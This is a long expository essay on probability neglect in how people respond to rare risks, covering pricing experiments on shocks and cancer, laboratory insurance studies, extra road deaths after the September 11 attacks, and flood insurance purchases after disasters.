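| School and description | Risk of 1 in 1,000,000 | Risk of 1 in 100,000 | Ratio of prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago, plain | $71 | $194 | 2.7 |
| Chicago, gruesome | $133 | $241 | 1.8 |
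| Harvard, plain | $59 | $241 | 4.1 |
| Harvard, gruesome | $211 | $250 | 1.2 |

Unlike the 1 per cent chance of a shock, these risks are about as small as those of many real catastrophes. However, each student was pricing a personal risk, not a disaster that kills thousands. None of the four price ratios comes close to the tenfold difference in risk. The Chicago students who read the plain description offered the equivalent of $71 million for each cancer prevented at the lower risk, but only $19 million at the higher one.

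The evidence that gruesome wording makes people less sensitive to probability is weaker. At Chicago, the tenfold increase in risk raised the average price by 173 per cent with the plain description and 81 per cent with the gruesome one, but the difference was not statistically significant. In dollars, the increases were nearly the same, at $123 and $108. Percentages are the better comparison because a cancer that is twice as bad should be worth twice as much to avoid at either risk. But the results also fit a simpler explanation, that the gruesome wording added about $50 to the price at either level of risk.

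At Harvard, the wording seemed to matter more. Among students who read the gruesome description, the median price was $200 for removing the smaller risk and $100 for removing the larger one. But only 28 students read that description, 15 in one group and 13 in the other. If one of the 13 had ticked $800 instead of $100, that group's average would have risen by $54, more than the $39 difference between the two groups' averages. The results from the two schools point in the same direction, which makes them somewhat more convincing, but both samples were small and consisted of law students.

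The list of amounts may also have made students look less sensitive to probability than they were. A student who valued preventing a cancer at $10 million would pay $10 to remove the smaller risk and $100 to remove the larger, but the form had no box for $10, so they had to tick $0 or $25. Students who would pay $100 or more to remove the smaller risk couldn't show a tenfold rise, because that required a box for at least $1,000 and the highest was "$800 or more". Sunstein warns that the medians should be interpreted with care because students had so few amounts to choose from.

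Zeckhauser and Sunstein also ran a revised version of the shock experiment and found no significant difference between what people would pay to eliminate a 1 per cent chance of a shock and what they would pay to eliminate a certain one. They report this in a footnote, without the prices or the number of participants. The experiment may have been too small to detect a real difference, so the result adds little weight to the 2001 prices.

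In all of these experiments, people were paying to avoid the risk completely. People pay extra to reduce a risk to zero, as the insect spray study shows, and this premium may be similar whether the risk starts at 1 in 1,000,000 or 1 in 100,000. To find out how much of the insensitivity to probability comes from this premium, researchers would need to ask people what they would pay to reduce a feared risk without eliminating it.

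### Fear, or the lack of a number

McGraw, Shafir and Todorov (2010) found, in *Valuing Money and Things*, that people's valuations of non-monetary gambles are typically less sensitive to probability than their valuations of monetary ones. Their explanation does not depend on fear. A monetary loss is already a number, so a person can combine a $20 loss with a 1 per cent chance and get at least a rough value. A shock has no such number, so it is hard to combine with a probability.

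In the shock experiment, the more frightening outcome is also the one without a monetary value, so the results cannot separate the two explanations. The arsenic experiments can, because neither the plain nor the gruesome description of cancer gives it a monetary value. Students' answers were already far from consistent across probabilities with the plain description, and the extra effect of the gruesome wording was uncertain, which favours the explanation of McGraw and colleagues. Sunstein's answer is that the word "cancer" frightens people by itself, so even the plain description was emotional.

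Sunstein also collects evidence that people respond weakly to differences between small probabilities even when they are not feeling strong emotions. In one experiment, the economist Howard Kunreuther and his colleagues found that people would pay about the same for insurance, on average, whether the risk was 1 in 100,000, 1 in 1,000,000 or 1 in 10 million. Each person saw only one of these risks. Few people know from experience whether 1 in 100,000 is a lot, so someone with nothing to compare it to may just think of it as small. Sunstein suggests that ignoring such differences is often reasonable for one person deciding alone. It is less excusable for a government, because a risk of 1 in 500,000 that hardly deserves one person's attention means 400 expected victims if 200 million people face it.

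In another of Rottenstreich and Hsee's experiments, 40 people chose between a kiss from their favourite film star and $50. When the chance of getting either prize was 1 per cent, 14 of 20 people (70 per cent) preferred the kiss, but when the prize was certain, only 7 of 20 (35 per cent) did. Klein and colleagues (2018) repeated the experiment with 7,218 people in *Many Labs 2*. In their study, 47 per cent chose the kiss when the prize was unlikely and 51 per cent when it was certain, a small difference in the opposite direction. The replication atlas of FORRT, a project that promotes reproducible research, lists this as the only replication of the 2001 paper and classes it as failed.

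Klein and colleagues did not test the shock prices, and a kiss arouses hope instead of fear, so the shock result could still be correct. But Rottenstreich and Hsee meant their theory to cover both hope and fear, and it failed the only large test on record. The shock result is striking, but other researchers still need to repeat it with a large sample.

The participants in these pricing experiments also paid nothing and faced no real danger. People who do not expect to pay may name a figure that expresses how much they dislike the idea of a shock, and that figure need not change with the odds. *Three studies on the neuroeconomics of decision-making* includes an experiment in which volunteers made choices about real but mild shocks to the top of the foot while a scanner recorded their brain activity. The experiment found evidence of probability weighting, but people who weight probabilities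 can still respond strongly to a change from 1 per cent to 99 per cent.

### When people attend to the odds

Showing people two probabilities to compare, rather than one in isolation, seems to only partly correct their neglect of probability. Sunstein cites two British surveys led by the economist Michael Jones-Lee. In one, more than 40 per cent of respondents said they would pay the same amount to reduce a risk of death despite a large difference in its probability. In the other, people would pay only 20 per cent more for three times the reduction in the risk of a serious injury (12 in 100,000 rather than 4 in 100,000).

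Giving people something familiar to compare a risk with also helps. Peter Sandman, a specialist in risk communication, and his colleagues compared responses to radiation from nuclear waste and from radon, a natural radioactive gas that can build up in basements. They expected nuclear waste to provoke outrage because someone else imposes the risk. People responded the same way to a nuclear waste risk of 1 in 100,000 as to one of 1 in 1,000,000, whereas a large difference in probability did affect responses to radon. Outrage had about as much effect on responses as a 4,000-fold difference in risk. Adding comparisons with normal levels of risk reduced this effect, but only to about that of a 2,000-fold difference.

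Even halved, the effect is still large. Sandman and colleagues found that a probability alone may not reassure angry people, even when they trust the person who gives it. A fuller explanation from a trusted, neutral source reduced their fear considerably. It included a comparison with background levels and a standard for when to act. These experiments measured how threatened people felt and what they intended to do, not how much they would pay.

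Sunstein expects people to pay more attention to probability when they can see what they lose by ignoring it. In an unpublished 2002 study that he cites, frequent travellers were willing to give up less money and waiting time than other people to reduce the small risk of an airline disaster. Markets may have a similar effect. Many car buyers could not say how likely a serious accident is in each car, but prices still reflect the differences because buyers who care about safety can move the price for everybody. Government responses to public fear have no such correction, and they worry Sunstein most.

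### Love Canal, Alar and what a death count omits

Sunstein argues that fearful citizens who neglect probability demand laws that take no account of it. He cites Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State where residents blamed illnesses on an abandoned chemical dump. The local health department published controlled studies that found little evidence of harm, but these did not calm people. One mother of three sick children took the figures as confirmation that the dump had made her children ill. The fear contributed to a federal law on cleaning up hazardous waste sites, which in Sunstein's view Congress passed without carefully considering how likely the clean-ups were to improve anyone's health. He also cites Alar, a chemical that growers used on apples. During a campaign that linked it to cancer in children, the Environmental Protection Agency stressed that the probability of cancer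 was low, but this did little to reduce public demand for action.

These cases are weaker evidence than the experiments, because Love Canal residents may simply have disbelieved the health department's figures.

Critics such as the psychologist Paul Slovic reply that the public's view of risk has a logic of its own, which Sunstein calls a "rival rationality". Experts mostly count expected deaths. Other people also care whether those at risk chose the risk, whether they can control it, and whether it falls unfairly on some of them. Sunstein accepts that these concerns can justify extra spending, for example when a hazard mainly threatens the poor. He also counts fear as a harm, so a rule that prevents very few deaths may still be worth its cost if it relieves enough anxiety. But he thinks probability neglect explains much of the disagreement between experts and the public.

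The reaction to shark attacks supports his view, since swimmers choose to take the risk. In the month to 4 September 2001, a news database recorded 940 references to shark attacks, although there was no reliable evidence that attacks had increased, and the authorities eventually adopted new regulations. His critics have a stronger case with nuclear waste. Zeckhauser and Sunstein themselves suggest that people may want compensation for the outrage of having a risk imposed on them, and that this amount may depend little on the odds. Someone who demands it may be responding to an injustice rather than misjudging the danger. Researchers could separate these explanations by asking people which of two waste dumps to clean up first, when the dumps are identical except that one is ten times as likely to cause illness. The outrage would be equal at both, so anyone who had no preference would be neglecting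 probability.

American courts have sometimes required regulators to consider probability regardless of public feeling. In 1980, the Supreme Court rejected the argument of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which regulates workplace hazards, that it could restrict a substance simply because it caused cancer. The Court suggested that a one-in-a-billion chance of cancer would be too small to justify regulation, while a one-in-a-thousand chance might well be large enough. The agency still had to decide what to do about the risks in between, which include the two in Sunstein's arsenic experiment.

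## Laboratory insurance: paying nothing or paying far too much

The people who priced electric shocks and cancer risks never had to pay the amounts they named. Researchers can avoid this weakness in insurance experiments by putting people's money at risk and selling them protection. In the first of two such experiments in *Insurance for low-probability hazards* (McClelland, Schulze and Coursey, 1993), people bid real money for insurance against losing $4, at probabilities from 0.01 to 0.9. The average bid stayed close to the expected loss except at 0.01, where the expected loss was 4 cents. There the bids formed two separate peaks, with some people bidding nothing and others bidding much more than 4 cents.

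Few people would think hard about 4 cents, so the second experiment kept the probability at 0.01 and raised the loss to $40, making the expected loss 40 cents. The same two peaks appeared and remained after 50 rounds.

Even over 50 rounds, there is about a 60 per cent chance that a loss with a 1 per cent chance in each round never occurs, so someone who bid nothing could easily finish without seeing a reason to change. In a later experiment, Royal (*Dynamics in risk taking with a low-probability hazard*, 2017) found that people insured less often when they faced the same risk over several periods.

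Overpaying was a more costly error than bidding nothing. By Bernoulli's rule, someone with $10,000 who buys this insurance for 40 cents is better off by less than a tenth of a cent, so a person who bid nothing gave up very little unless the insurance was on sale for well under 40 cents. A person who paid $2 a round would have spent $100 over 50 rounds to avoid $20 of expected losses. When a house is at stake, going uninsured is the worse error because it can end in ruin, while overpaying wastes some money every year.

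A bid of zero in an experiment with small stakes is weak evidence of how people treat a catastrophe. In *Protecting Against Low-Probability Disasters* (Schade, Kunreuther and Koellinger, 2012), participants faced large stakes and very small probabilities. Many still would not pay anything for insurance, even when they knew the exact odds, and many others would pay surprisingly large amounts.

### What the average hides

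If half the bidders in the $40 experiment offer nothing and the other half offer 80 cents, the average bid is 40 cents, which equals the expected loss. An insurer that knew only the average and charged 60 cents would expect no customers, but half the group would buy. A frightening public warning might persuade some of those who bid nothing to insure, but it might also push the high bidders further from a sensible price.

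A single set of prospect theory curves, fitted to typical answers, also cannot produce a cluster of people who pay nothing. The curves that Tversky and Kahneman estimated in 1992, for example, imply that people would pay about $1 to avoid a 1 per cent chance of losing $40.

The problem gets worse at smaller probabilities, which the curves overweight even more. *Insurance and Probability Weighting Functions* (al-Nowaihi and Dhami, 2009) shows that under the standard weighting functions, people would insure fully against any sufficiently rare loss, even at an unfair premium with a fixed cost on top. On the 1992 curves, someone would pay about 20 times the expected loss to insure against a one-in-a-million event. In reality, many people ignore events that rare.

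### Likely small losses or unlikely large ones

An older set of experiments suggested that people normally neglect unlikely losses. Slovic, Fischhoff and colleagues (1977) reported in *Preference for Insuring against Probable Small Losses* that people bought more insurance against fairly likely small losses than against unlikely large ones. Risk aversion implies the opposite, since insurance is most useful against a loss too big to absorb.

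*To Insure or not to Insure?* (Theil, 2000) describes the game behind this result. Participants imagined urns of 1,000 red and blue balls and lost points if they drew a blue one. One urn held a single blue ball with a loss of 1,000 points, and another held 250 with a loss of 4 points each. The insurance premium was always 1 point, equal to the expected loss from every urn. The researchers asked participants to finish with as few negative points as possible.

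That goal gives no reason to prefer one policy to another, because each policy's premium equals the average loss it covers. Losing points also can't ruin anybody. A player who wants the best chance of a perfect score should leave the rarest loss uninsured, since it has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening.

Theil gave 118 students in Vienna a similar questionnaire, with sums of money instead of points and the odds stated as losses per thousand. Their preference ran the other way:

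| Chance of loss | Loss in the 1977 game (points) | Loss in Vienna (money) | Vienna students who insured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 100,000 | 60% |
| 0.005 | 200 | 20,000 | 59% |
| 0.01 | 100 | 10,000 | 57% |
| 0.05 | 20 | 2,000 | 42% |
| 0.1 | 10 | 1,000 | 37% |
| 0.25 | 4 | 400 | 28% |

Other attempts to repeat the 1977 result had already produced conflicting findings. When Henri Loubergé and François Outreville showed people one risk at a time, most preferred to insure against the rare, large losses. When they showed all the risks together, between 40 and 60 per cent of people insured against each one, with no clear pattern.

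Theil pooled four groups of participants from these studies and concluded that the original preference came from the use of urns and points. The comparison can't show which of the two was responsible. Only the 1977 group played for points and only the Vienna group read odds per thousand, so anything else unusual about either group could also explain the difference.

Kunreuther and Slovic (1977), in *Economics, Psychology and Protective Behavior*, describe a five-hour computer game in which people ran a farm, choosing crops and fertilisers each year and deciding which natural hazards to insure against. Their pay depended on their earnings in the game. They too tended to insure against likely small losses but not rare large ones. Players learned partly from experience over the years of the game, however, which may explain some of the neglect of rare losses.

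Economists later ran a cleaner test with stated odds and real money. Participants earned $60 by passing a general-knowledge quiz, then faced 18 gambles in which they could lose some or all of it, knowing that one gamble would count. The economists varied the probability of a loss but kept the expected loss and the insurer's mark-up the same. More people bought insurance when the loss was rarer and larger, which contradicts the 1977 result. The economists concluded that if people underinsure against real catastrophes, low probability alone can't be the reason.

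This is the better evidence on how people answer a direct question about insurance. But laboratory participants who are asked 18 times whether they want insurance cannot overlook the risk, and overlooking it may be the main reason people outside the laboratory go uninsured.

People's responses also depend on whether they are offered insurance at a set price or asked what they would pay. In *Black swan protection*, Morone and Ozdemir (2012) had 96 people in Germany earn money, then put all or half of it at risk with a probability of 0.01 or 0.005. Half the participants decided whether to buy insurance at a price equal to the expected loss. At the higher probability, 79 per cent of them bought it, whether they could lose everything or half. At the lower probability, 71 per cent bought it when they could lose everything and 63 per cent when they could lose half. The other participants named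 the highest price they would pay. Their prices rose with the size of the loss but barely changed when the probability doubled.

Nobody in the pricing group bid zero. Those who had earned 500 units offered 179 on average to avoid a 1 per cent chance of losing them all, when the expected loss was 5. The procedure may have encouraged high bids, because the computer drew the price of insurance at random between zero and everything the person had earned, and that range could make 179 look moderate. How many people pay nothing and how many pay far too much therefore depends a good deal on how researchers ask.

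### A threshold for concern

In 1977, Slovic and colleagues offered two explanations for neglect. One, which prospect theory also assumes, was that each additional dollar lost hurts less than the one before, so a small chance of a large loss feels less bad than paying the fair premium. This might explain why some people refuse to insure, but it can't explain why others bid many times the expected loss. The other explanation was a threshold probability below which people don't consider the size of the loss and refuse to protect themselves at all.

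Kunreuther and Slovic argue that the habit of ignoring remote dangers is understandable, because people have a "finite reservoir of concern" and would get little done if they worried about every one. This is a claim about how people behave, separate from the philosophical case for treating tiny probabilities as zero.

Seat belts illustrate how a threshold could work. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1985), in *Behavioral Decision Theory Perspectives on Protective Behavior*, put the chance of a fatal accident at about 1 in 3.5 million per car trip, and fewer than one in five American motorists then wore a belt. Over 50 years of driving, or about 40,000 trips, the chance of being killed is about 1 per cent, and the chance of at least one disabling injury is 33 per cent. In laboratory experiments, people who considered the lifetime figures favoured seat belts more than people who considered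 a single trip. The benefit relative to the effort is the same either way, since wearing a belt for life means fastening it 40,000 times. A threshold explains the difference, because the lifetime risk is large enough to get people's attention.

### The cost of finding out

Kunreuther and Pauly show in *Ignoring Disaster* (2001) and *Neglecting Disaster* (2004) that a person who calculates correctly can also ignore rare losses. They assume that a homeowner knows how much she could lose but not the probability of a loss or the price of insurance. Finding out both takes time and effort. She can ignore insurance, do the research and then decide, or buy from the first insurer she contacts.

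Suppose a homeowner has $200,000 in total, half of it in a house that an earthquake might destroy, and that insurers charge 20 per cent more than the expected loss. If the chance of an earthquake is 1 in 100 a year, the premium is $1,200. By Bernoulli's rule the cover is worth $1,381 to her, so she gains $181 by buying it. At 1 in 1,000 the gain is only about $19. If she values an evening at $50, spending one researching insurance can be worthwhile in the first case but not in the second. So even if she doesn't distort any probabilities, there is a threshold somewhere between the two below which the research isn't worth her time.

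Her threshold depends on the size of the loss, unlike a fixed limit on concern. If the house were 90 per cent of her wealth, insurance against a 1 in 1,000 chance would be worth about $244 more than its price, and the evening's research could easily be worthwhile.

A homeowner who trusts insurers to charge a reasonable mark-up can buy insurance without researching the risk, since she can roughly estimate it from the premium. The effort of research therefore stops her from buying only if she also suspects that insurance is a bad deal. Kunreuther and Pauly suggest that many people suspect this, and that persistent sales agents add to the suspicion because customers assume the premium must cover a large commission. They cite a survey of Californians who were not poor but had no health insurance. Few had looked into it, and they tended to guess that premiums were much higher than they were.

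### Evidence that separates the two accounts

If people ignore rare losses because finding out the odds takes too much effort, telling them the odds should remove most of the neglect. In a web experiment in *Insurance Decisionmaking for Rare Events*, Kunreuther and Pauly told participants how likely a hurricane was and how much it would cost them, and 63 per cent then made choices consistent with expected-utility theory. This result partly supports that explanation, but the choices of more than a third of participants need another one.

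The high-stakes experiment by Schade and colleagues is harder to reconcile with the idea that people neglect small risks because finding out the odds takes effort. Many participants who knew the exact probability still refused to pay anything. Fewer refused when the probability was ambiguous, but neglect should be more common with unknown odds if effort were the reason. The vague wording may have made the loss seem more likely, raising it above the threshold at which some people start to take a risk seriously.

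McClelland and colleagues' results also fit a threshold better. When the researchers raised the loss tenfold at the same probability, some people still bid nothing. But the larger loss was only $40, so both amounts may have been too small to be worth any effort. Kunreuther and Pauly interpret the zero bids as a sign that some people treated the probability as zero.

In the most direct test of a threshold, people's answers did not match their behaviour. Morone and Ozdemir asked participants for the lowest probability at which they would insure at a price equal to the expected loss. The average answers ranged from 3.7 to 9 per cent, although most of those offered a policy had just bought one against a risk of 1 per cent or less. A person's stated threshold also did not predict how much they would bid. People may be unable to report a threshold that they apply without thinking, and Morone and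 Ozdemir considered the answers too high to interpret. But a threshold that people cannot state is difficult to test, because a researcher can always set it after seeing who paid nothing.

The difference between the accounts may matter less outside the laboratory, because many people never ask for the odds. Kunreuther and Pauly cite an experiment on business decisions in which only 22 per cent of participants looked for any information about probabilities. Even among people given precise figures, fewer than 20 per cent mentioned them when explaining their choices.

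Neither account explains the high bids. Schade and colleagues found that when the odds were ambiguous, what people would pay depended much more on worry than on their own estimate of the probability. Making the loss 1,000 times more likely barely changed their bids. This resembles the response to electric shocks, and it suggests that people who do start thinking about a rare loss may offer far too much for insurance rather than a sensible amount.

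An event may start people thinking about a risk. In the 1930s, American insurers began offering extra cover with fire insurance for tornadoes, explosions, riots and hail, but few homeowners bought it. In 1938, New England had its first hurricane in a century. According to Kunreuther and Pauly, many homeowners then wanted the extra cover, and many banks began to require it for a mortgage.

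## Road deaths after the September 11 attacks

Someone who overpays for insurance after a disaster loses only money, but someone who avoids a frightening risk can be hurt or killed if the alternative is more dangerous. On 11 September 2001, terrorists hijacked four airliners in the United States and killed about 3,000 people. Many Americans avoided flying in the following months, and some drove instead.

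A dread risk is an unlikely event that kills many people at once, and people fear it more than its yearly death toll would suggest. By contrast, preventable medical errors killed an estimated 44,000 to 98,000 people a year in American hospitals, yet few people who learn this avoid hospitals. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer hypothesized that dread after the September 11 attacks led Americans to fly less, that some of them drove instead, and that some of those drivers died in crashes. He estimated the number of these deaths using three months of data in *Dread Risk, September 11, and Fatal Traffic Accidents* (2004) and 18 months in *Out of the Frying Pan into the Fire* (2006).

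### From fewer flights to more road deaths

Airline figures clearly show that people flew less after the attacks. Passengers flew 20 per cent fewer miles in October 2001 than a year earlier, 17 per cent fewer in November and 12 per cent fewer in December.

Nobody recorded how many of the missing passengers drove, so Gigerenzer looked for signs of them in government estimates of road traffic. If people were switching, driving should have risen suddenly after the attacks and the rise should later have faded. It should also have been largest on rural interstate highways, which carry much of the long-distance traffic. The table gives the change in miles driven from the same months a year earlier:

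| Period | All roads | Rural interstates |
|---|---|---|
| January to August 2001 | +0.9% | +1.0% |
| October to December 2001 | +2.8% | +5.2% |
| January to March 2002 | +3.1% | +3.7% |
| April to September 2002 | +2.9% | +2.2% |
| October 2002 to March 2003 | +0.5% | −0.2% |

The last row compares traffic with that of a winter when it was already unusually heavy, so it does not support Gigerenzer's conclusion that traffic had returned to normal after a year. If rural interstate traffic had returned to its earlier trend, it would have fallen by about 2 per cent, not 0.2 per cent. People may have stopped switching from flying to driving, while those who had already switched kept driving.

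For the third step, Gigerenzer needed to estimate how many fatal crashes would have happened without the attacks. He took the average for each calendar month from 1996 to 2000 and added nine crashes, because the first eight months of 2001 had been slightly above that average. Fatal crashes exceeded this baseline in every month from October 2001 to September 2002, by a total of 1,505. Each fatal crash killed 1.06 people on average, so he estimated 1,595 extra deaths, about six times the 256 people he counted as killed on the four planes.

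The excess averaged about 125 crashes a month. For a given month, the baseline year furthest from the average typically differed from it by about 115 crashes, so one high month would be little evidence of a real increase. Twelve high months in a row are much harder to explain by chance, but any lasting change in road conditions or the economy could also have produced them.

### How much more dangerous driving is

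Sivak and Flannagan, road-safety researchers at the University of Michigan, compared the risks of flying and driving in *Flying and Driving after the September 11 Attacks* (American Scientist, 2003). The danger of a flight depends mostly on the number of take-offs and landings, not on the distance. From 1992 to 2001, 433 passengers died on the domestic flights of ten major American airlines, including 232 on the hijacked planes. Dividing by the number of passengers carried gives a risk of death of about 1 in 13 million per nonstop flight.

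They based their estimate of driving risk on rural interstates, the safest roads. In 2000, 1,511 drivers died there over 345 billion kilometres, or 4.4 deaths per billion kilometres. A nonstop flight is about as dangerous as driving 18 kilometres (11 miles), and many people live further than that from an airport. Over 1,157 kilometres, the length of an average nonstop flight, driving is about 65 times as dangerous as flying. Per billion miles, that is 7 deaths for drivers and about 0.11 for air passengers. Other comparisons give a smaller ratio, such as the National Safety Council figure of 37 for the late 1990s, cited by the psychologist David Myers in the Los Angeles Times (2004).

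Sivak and Flannagan then worked out how many attacks would have made flying as dangerous as driving. About 28,000 passengers would have had to die over the ten years, the equivalent of 120 attacks on the scale of September 11, or one a month. The ten airlines carried about 46 million passengers a month. Even if terrorists had been certain to hijack another four planes in the coming month, a traveller's risk on any one flight would have been about 1 in 200,000, the same as driving the length of an average flight.

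The driving figure is an average that includes drunk and reckless drivers, so a careful driver faces less risk. But that driver would have to be 65 times safer than average for the average trip to be as safe by road as by air.

### Whether the extra driving explains the deaths

Driving is so much riskier than flying that any large switch to driving must have caused deaths, but the extra miles look too few to explain 1,595 of them. Road crashes killed 42,119 Americans in 2001. If traffic grew about two percentage points faster for a year than it had before the attacks, the extra miles would account for some 840 deaths at the usual rate. In late 2001, Myers calculated that if Americans flew 20 per cent less and drove half the missing miles, about 800 more people would die on the roads in the next year. Long-distance highways could have contributed only a small part of such an increase, because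 a 5 per cent rise in traffic on rural interstates for a whole year would kill only about 75 more drivers.

Sivak and Flannagan (2004), in *Consequences for road traffic fatalities of the reduction in flying*, found that most of the extra deaths happened in places that a simple switch from flying to driving would not explain. They projected deaths for the last three months of 2001 from the change between 2000 and 2001 in the months before the attacks, and calculated that there were 1,018 more than expected. Gigerenzer's first paper estimated 353, so the choice of baseline changes the estimate almost threefold. According to the University of Michigan's *Roadway deaths up after 9/11 due largely to local driving* (2004), miles driven on rural interstates rose 4 per cent more than expected but deaths there only 1 per cent more. Local roads accounted for 45 per cent of the increase, and pedestrians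 and cyclists for a disproportionate share. Driver deaths rose no faster than passenger deaths, which doesn't suggest that business travellers were driving alone to meetings instead of flying. The researchers thought that many people had cancelled their flights and taken leisure trips by car with their families.

Three Cornell University researchers, Garrick Blalock, Vrinda Kadiyali and Daniel Simon, tested whether bad weather or poor roads could explain the rise in road deaths. Either would affect lorries as well as private cars, but only crashes involving non-commercial vehicles became more deadly. This comparison is less useful for ruling out economic causes, because a slump could reduce freight traffic and hide a rise in the danger of each lorry journey. The Cornell Daily Sun's *Fear of Flying Leads to More Driving Deaths* (2005) reports the researchers' early estimate of 1,200 extra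 deaths. Their final estimate was 327 extra deaths a month in late 2001 and as many as 2,300 in all, but extra driving accounted for only about 185 of the 327.

Stress may also have made driving more dangerous. *Driving Under the Influence (of Stress)*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes work by Alexander Rothman and his colleagues at the University of Minnesota on whether the effect depended on distance from the attacks. *Terrorism, dread risk and bicycle accidents* (Ayton, Murray and Hampton, 2019) recounts the dispute that followed. Rothman's group found a significant rise in deaths only in the Northeast, where police also issued more citations for driving under the influence of alcohol or drugs. The group added that American driving had grown by an average of 2.91 per cent a year since 1970. By that standard, growth after the attacks was normal, while growth in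 early 2001 was unusually slow.

Wolfgang Gaissmaier and Gigerenzer replied in 2012 with figures for each state. As Ayton and colleagues report, the average state's monthly driving rose by 27.2 miles per inhabitant in the last months of 2001, compared with 9.9 in the same months of the previous five years. The rise was only slightly larger near New York. It was much larger in states with more highway miles or more cars per inhabitant, and deaths rose most where driving rose most. This pattern fits a switch to driving better than it fits stress, since people have no reason to be more upset in states with more roads. The earlier finding of no significant national increase in driving is weak evidence against such a switch, because that test compared only three months in each of three years.

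State figures still don't identify who died. *Dread Risk, September 11, and Fatal Traffic Accidents: An Example of the Ecological Fallacy?*, a comment on Gigerenzer's first paper, argues that totals can't show whether the victims would otherwise have flown. The ecological fallacy is inferring what individuals did from figures for a whole population. A study of individual crash victims would be more convincing, but investigators would need to know what each victim would have done without the attacks.

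*Driving deaths and injuries post-9/11* (Deonandan and Backwell, 2011) examined only the first 20 days after the attacks and found more minor injuries than in 2000 but little change in the death rate. This is weak evidence against Gigerenzer's findings, because nearly four-fifths of the excess crashes he reported came in 2002.

Together, the studies indicate that the attacks likely led to extra road deaths, probably more than a thousand, but they don't establish how many of the victims were avoiding a flight.

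### Madrid and London

In March 2004, bombs on four commuter trains in Madrid killed 191 people. *Avoiding the Death Risk of Avoiding a Dread Risk* (2005), by López-Rousseau, reports that Spaniards took fewer trains afterwards but did not drive more, and road deaths did not rise. Spain had fewer cars and better public transport than the United States, and decades of terrorist attacks there may have made this one less shocking.

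The July 2005 bombings of three underground trains and a bus in London killed 52 people. Ayton and colleagues used data from earlier years to predict travel by each means without the attacks. Over the following nine months, Londoners made 7.1 per cent fewer underground journeys than predicted, while a survey of main roads counted 10.6 per cent more cyclists. In 2004, about 153 people died per billion cycling trips in London, compared with about 9 per billion underground trips. In the second half of 2005, 214 more cyclists than predicted were killed or injured, an increase of 15.4 per cent. Car casualties didn't rise, which is unsurprising in a city where parking is scarce and few commuters drive.

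The rise in cycling casualties was barely statistically significant, and most of the casualties were injuries, not deaths. Still, the evidence from the three cities suggests that the danger of avoiding a dread risk depends heavily on the available alternatives.

### Dread, inconvenience or a reasonable fear of more attacks

Gigerenzer discusses three possible reasons why people avoid dread risks. Early humans lived in small bands that might not have survived losing many members at once, so people may have evolved to learn this kind of fear from a single event. People may also not know how dangerous driving is. Or they may fear risks they can't control, although car passengers have little control and usually feel little fear. He doesn't think any of these explains the avoidance on its own. Probability neglect could add to the effect, because someone who pictures a hijacking may pay little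 attention to how rare hijackings are.

Travellers may have avoided flying because airports had become more unpleasant, rather than out of fear. Simon told The Cornell Daily Sun that his team could not tell whether fear or "the hassle of security" had put travellers off. In a separate study, *The Impact of Post-9/11 Airport Security Measures* (Blalock, Kadiyali and Simon, 2007) estimated the effect of checked-baggage screening, which airports had introduced at different times. Screening cut the number of passengers starting their journeys by about 6 per cent. It didn't reduce the number of connecting passengers, who were on the same flights but did not go through security. The researchers estimated that over 100 people died because screening led travellers to drive instead.

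That shows inconvenience can move people onto the roads, but bag screening came too late to explain most of the earlier deaths. Many airports began it only in the last weeks of 2002, after Gigerenzer's year of excess deaths had ended. Earlier measures, such as arriving two hours before a flight and queuing for hand searches, could have had a similar effect. *On the Impacts of September 11th on Intercity Passenger Travel*, a modelling study of three intercity routes, predicts that cutting inspection time from an hour to half an hour would raise air travel's share of journeys from 41 to 46 per cent.

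Fear of further attacks was also reasonable in the autumn of 2001, when nobody knew whether more hijackers were waiting. The view that the attacks were an aberration was easier to defend three years later, when political scientist John Mueller argued for it in *A False Sense of Insecurity* (2004). He noted that no other terrorist attack had ever killed more than 329 people. But even in 2001, a traveller had to expect roughly one attack a month on the scale of September 11 for driving to seem safer than flying.

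### Which choices were mistakes

People who stayed at home or took a train may not have made a mistake, since they gave up a trip or some time to avoid a risk they disliked. Driving a long distance to be safer was a mistake, because it raised the danger the driver wanted to reduce. It would have made sense only for someone who expected terrorist attacks about once a month.

Driving for other reasons is easier to defend. Driving the length of an average flight adds a risk of death of about 5 in a million. A traveller who values their own life at $5 million would value avoiding that risk at $25. Someone who knows this might reasonably accept the risk to avoid a long queue or several hours of fear. But the $25 covers only the driver's own risk, and driving also endangers passengers, pedestrians and other motorists.

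Road statistics record deaths but not the reasons for the journeys, so nobody can say how many of the extra drivers wrongly believed driving was safer than flying. Gigerenzer proposes telling the public that driving a dozen miles is as dangerous as taking a nonstop flight. This would help people who believed driving was safer, but it would do less for those who knew it wasn't and were too frightened to fly.

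## Floods and epidemics: protection bought after a disaster and then dropped

Airline and road figures show how people react in the year or two after a disaster. Flood insurance records cover a much longer period, because the US government has run the main programme since 1968 and counts every policy. Ordinary US home insurance excludes floods, so homeowners who want cover usually buy a separate policy from the National Flood Insurance Program and renew it every year. Private companies sell the policies, but the government sets the prices and bears the losses.

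Most homeowners do not have flood insurance. The government maps high-risk zones, where the chance of a flood is at least 1 per cent a year. According to a Congressional Budget Office report cited in *InsurAgent* (2025), a paper about simulating insurance buyers with a language model, the government's flood insurance programme covers only 18 per cent of properties in those zones and 4 per cent outside them. Other researchers put the share inside the zones at close to 50 per cent, so the exact level is uncertain.

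### What a flood does to insurance sales

In *Learning about an Infrequent Event* (2014), Gallagher matched insurance records with 643 floods between 1990 and 2007 that the president declared disasters. Of the 2,704 counties in the data, 92 per cent had at least one of these floods. He counted a town as flooded if it received federal money to repair public property, and compared the number of policies per person with the number in the year before the flood, allowing for trends in each state. This comparison isolates the effect of a flood unusually well because a flood does not change the price of a policy and chance largely decides which year a town floods.

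Sales of flood insurance were flat in the years before a flood. The number of policies rose by 8 per cent in the year of the flood and was 9 per cent above its pre-flood level the year after. The increase then shrank steadily, and after nine years it was too small to distinguish from zero. These are percentages of existing policies, so in a town where 18 homes in 100 had insurance, the peak would be just under 20 in 100. Most people without insurance before a flood still had none afterwards.

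A second flood in the same town produced the same rise and decline in protection. Floods that did little damage had the same effect as costly ones, so people do not seem to have been learning how much damage a flood does.

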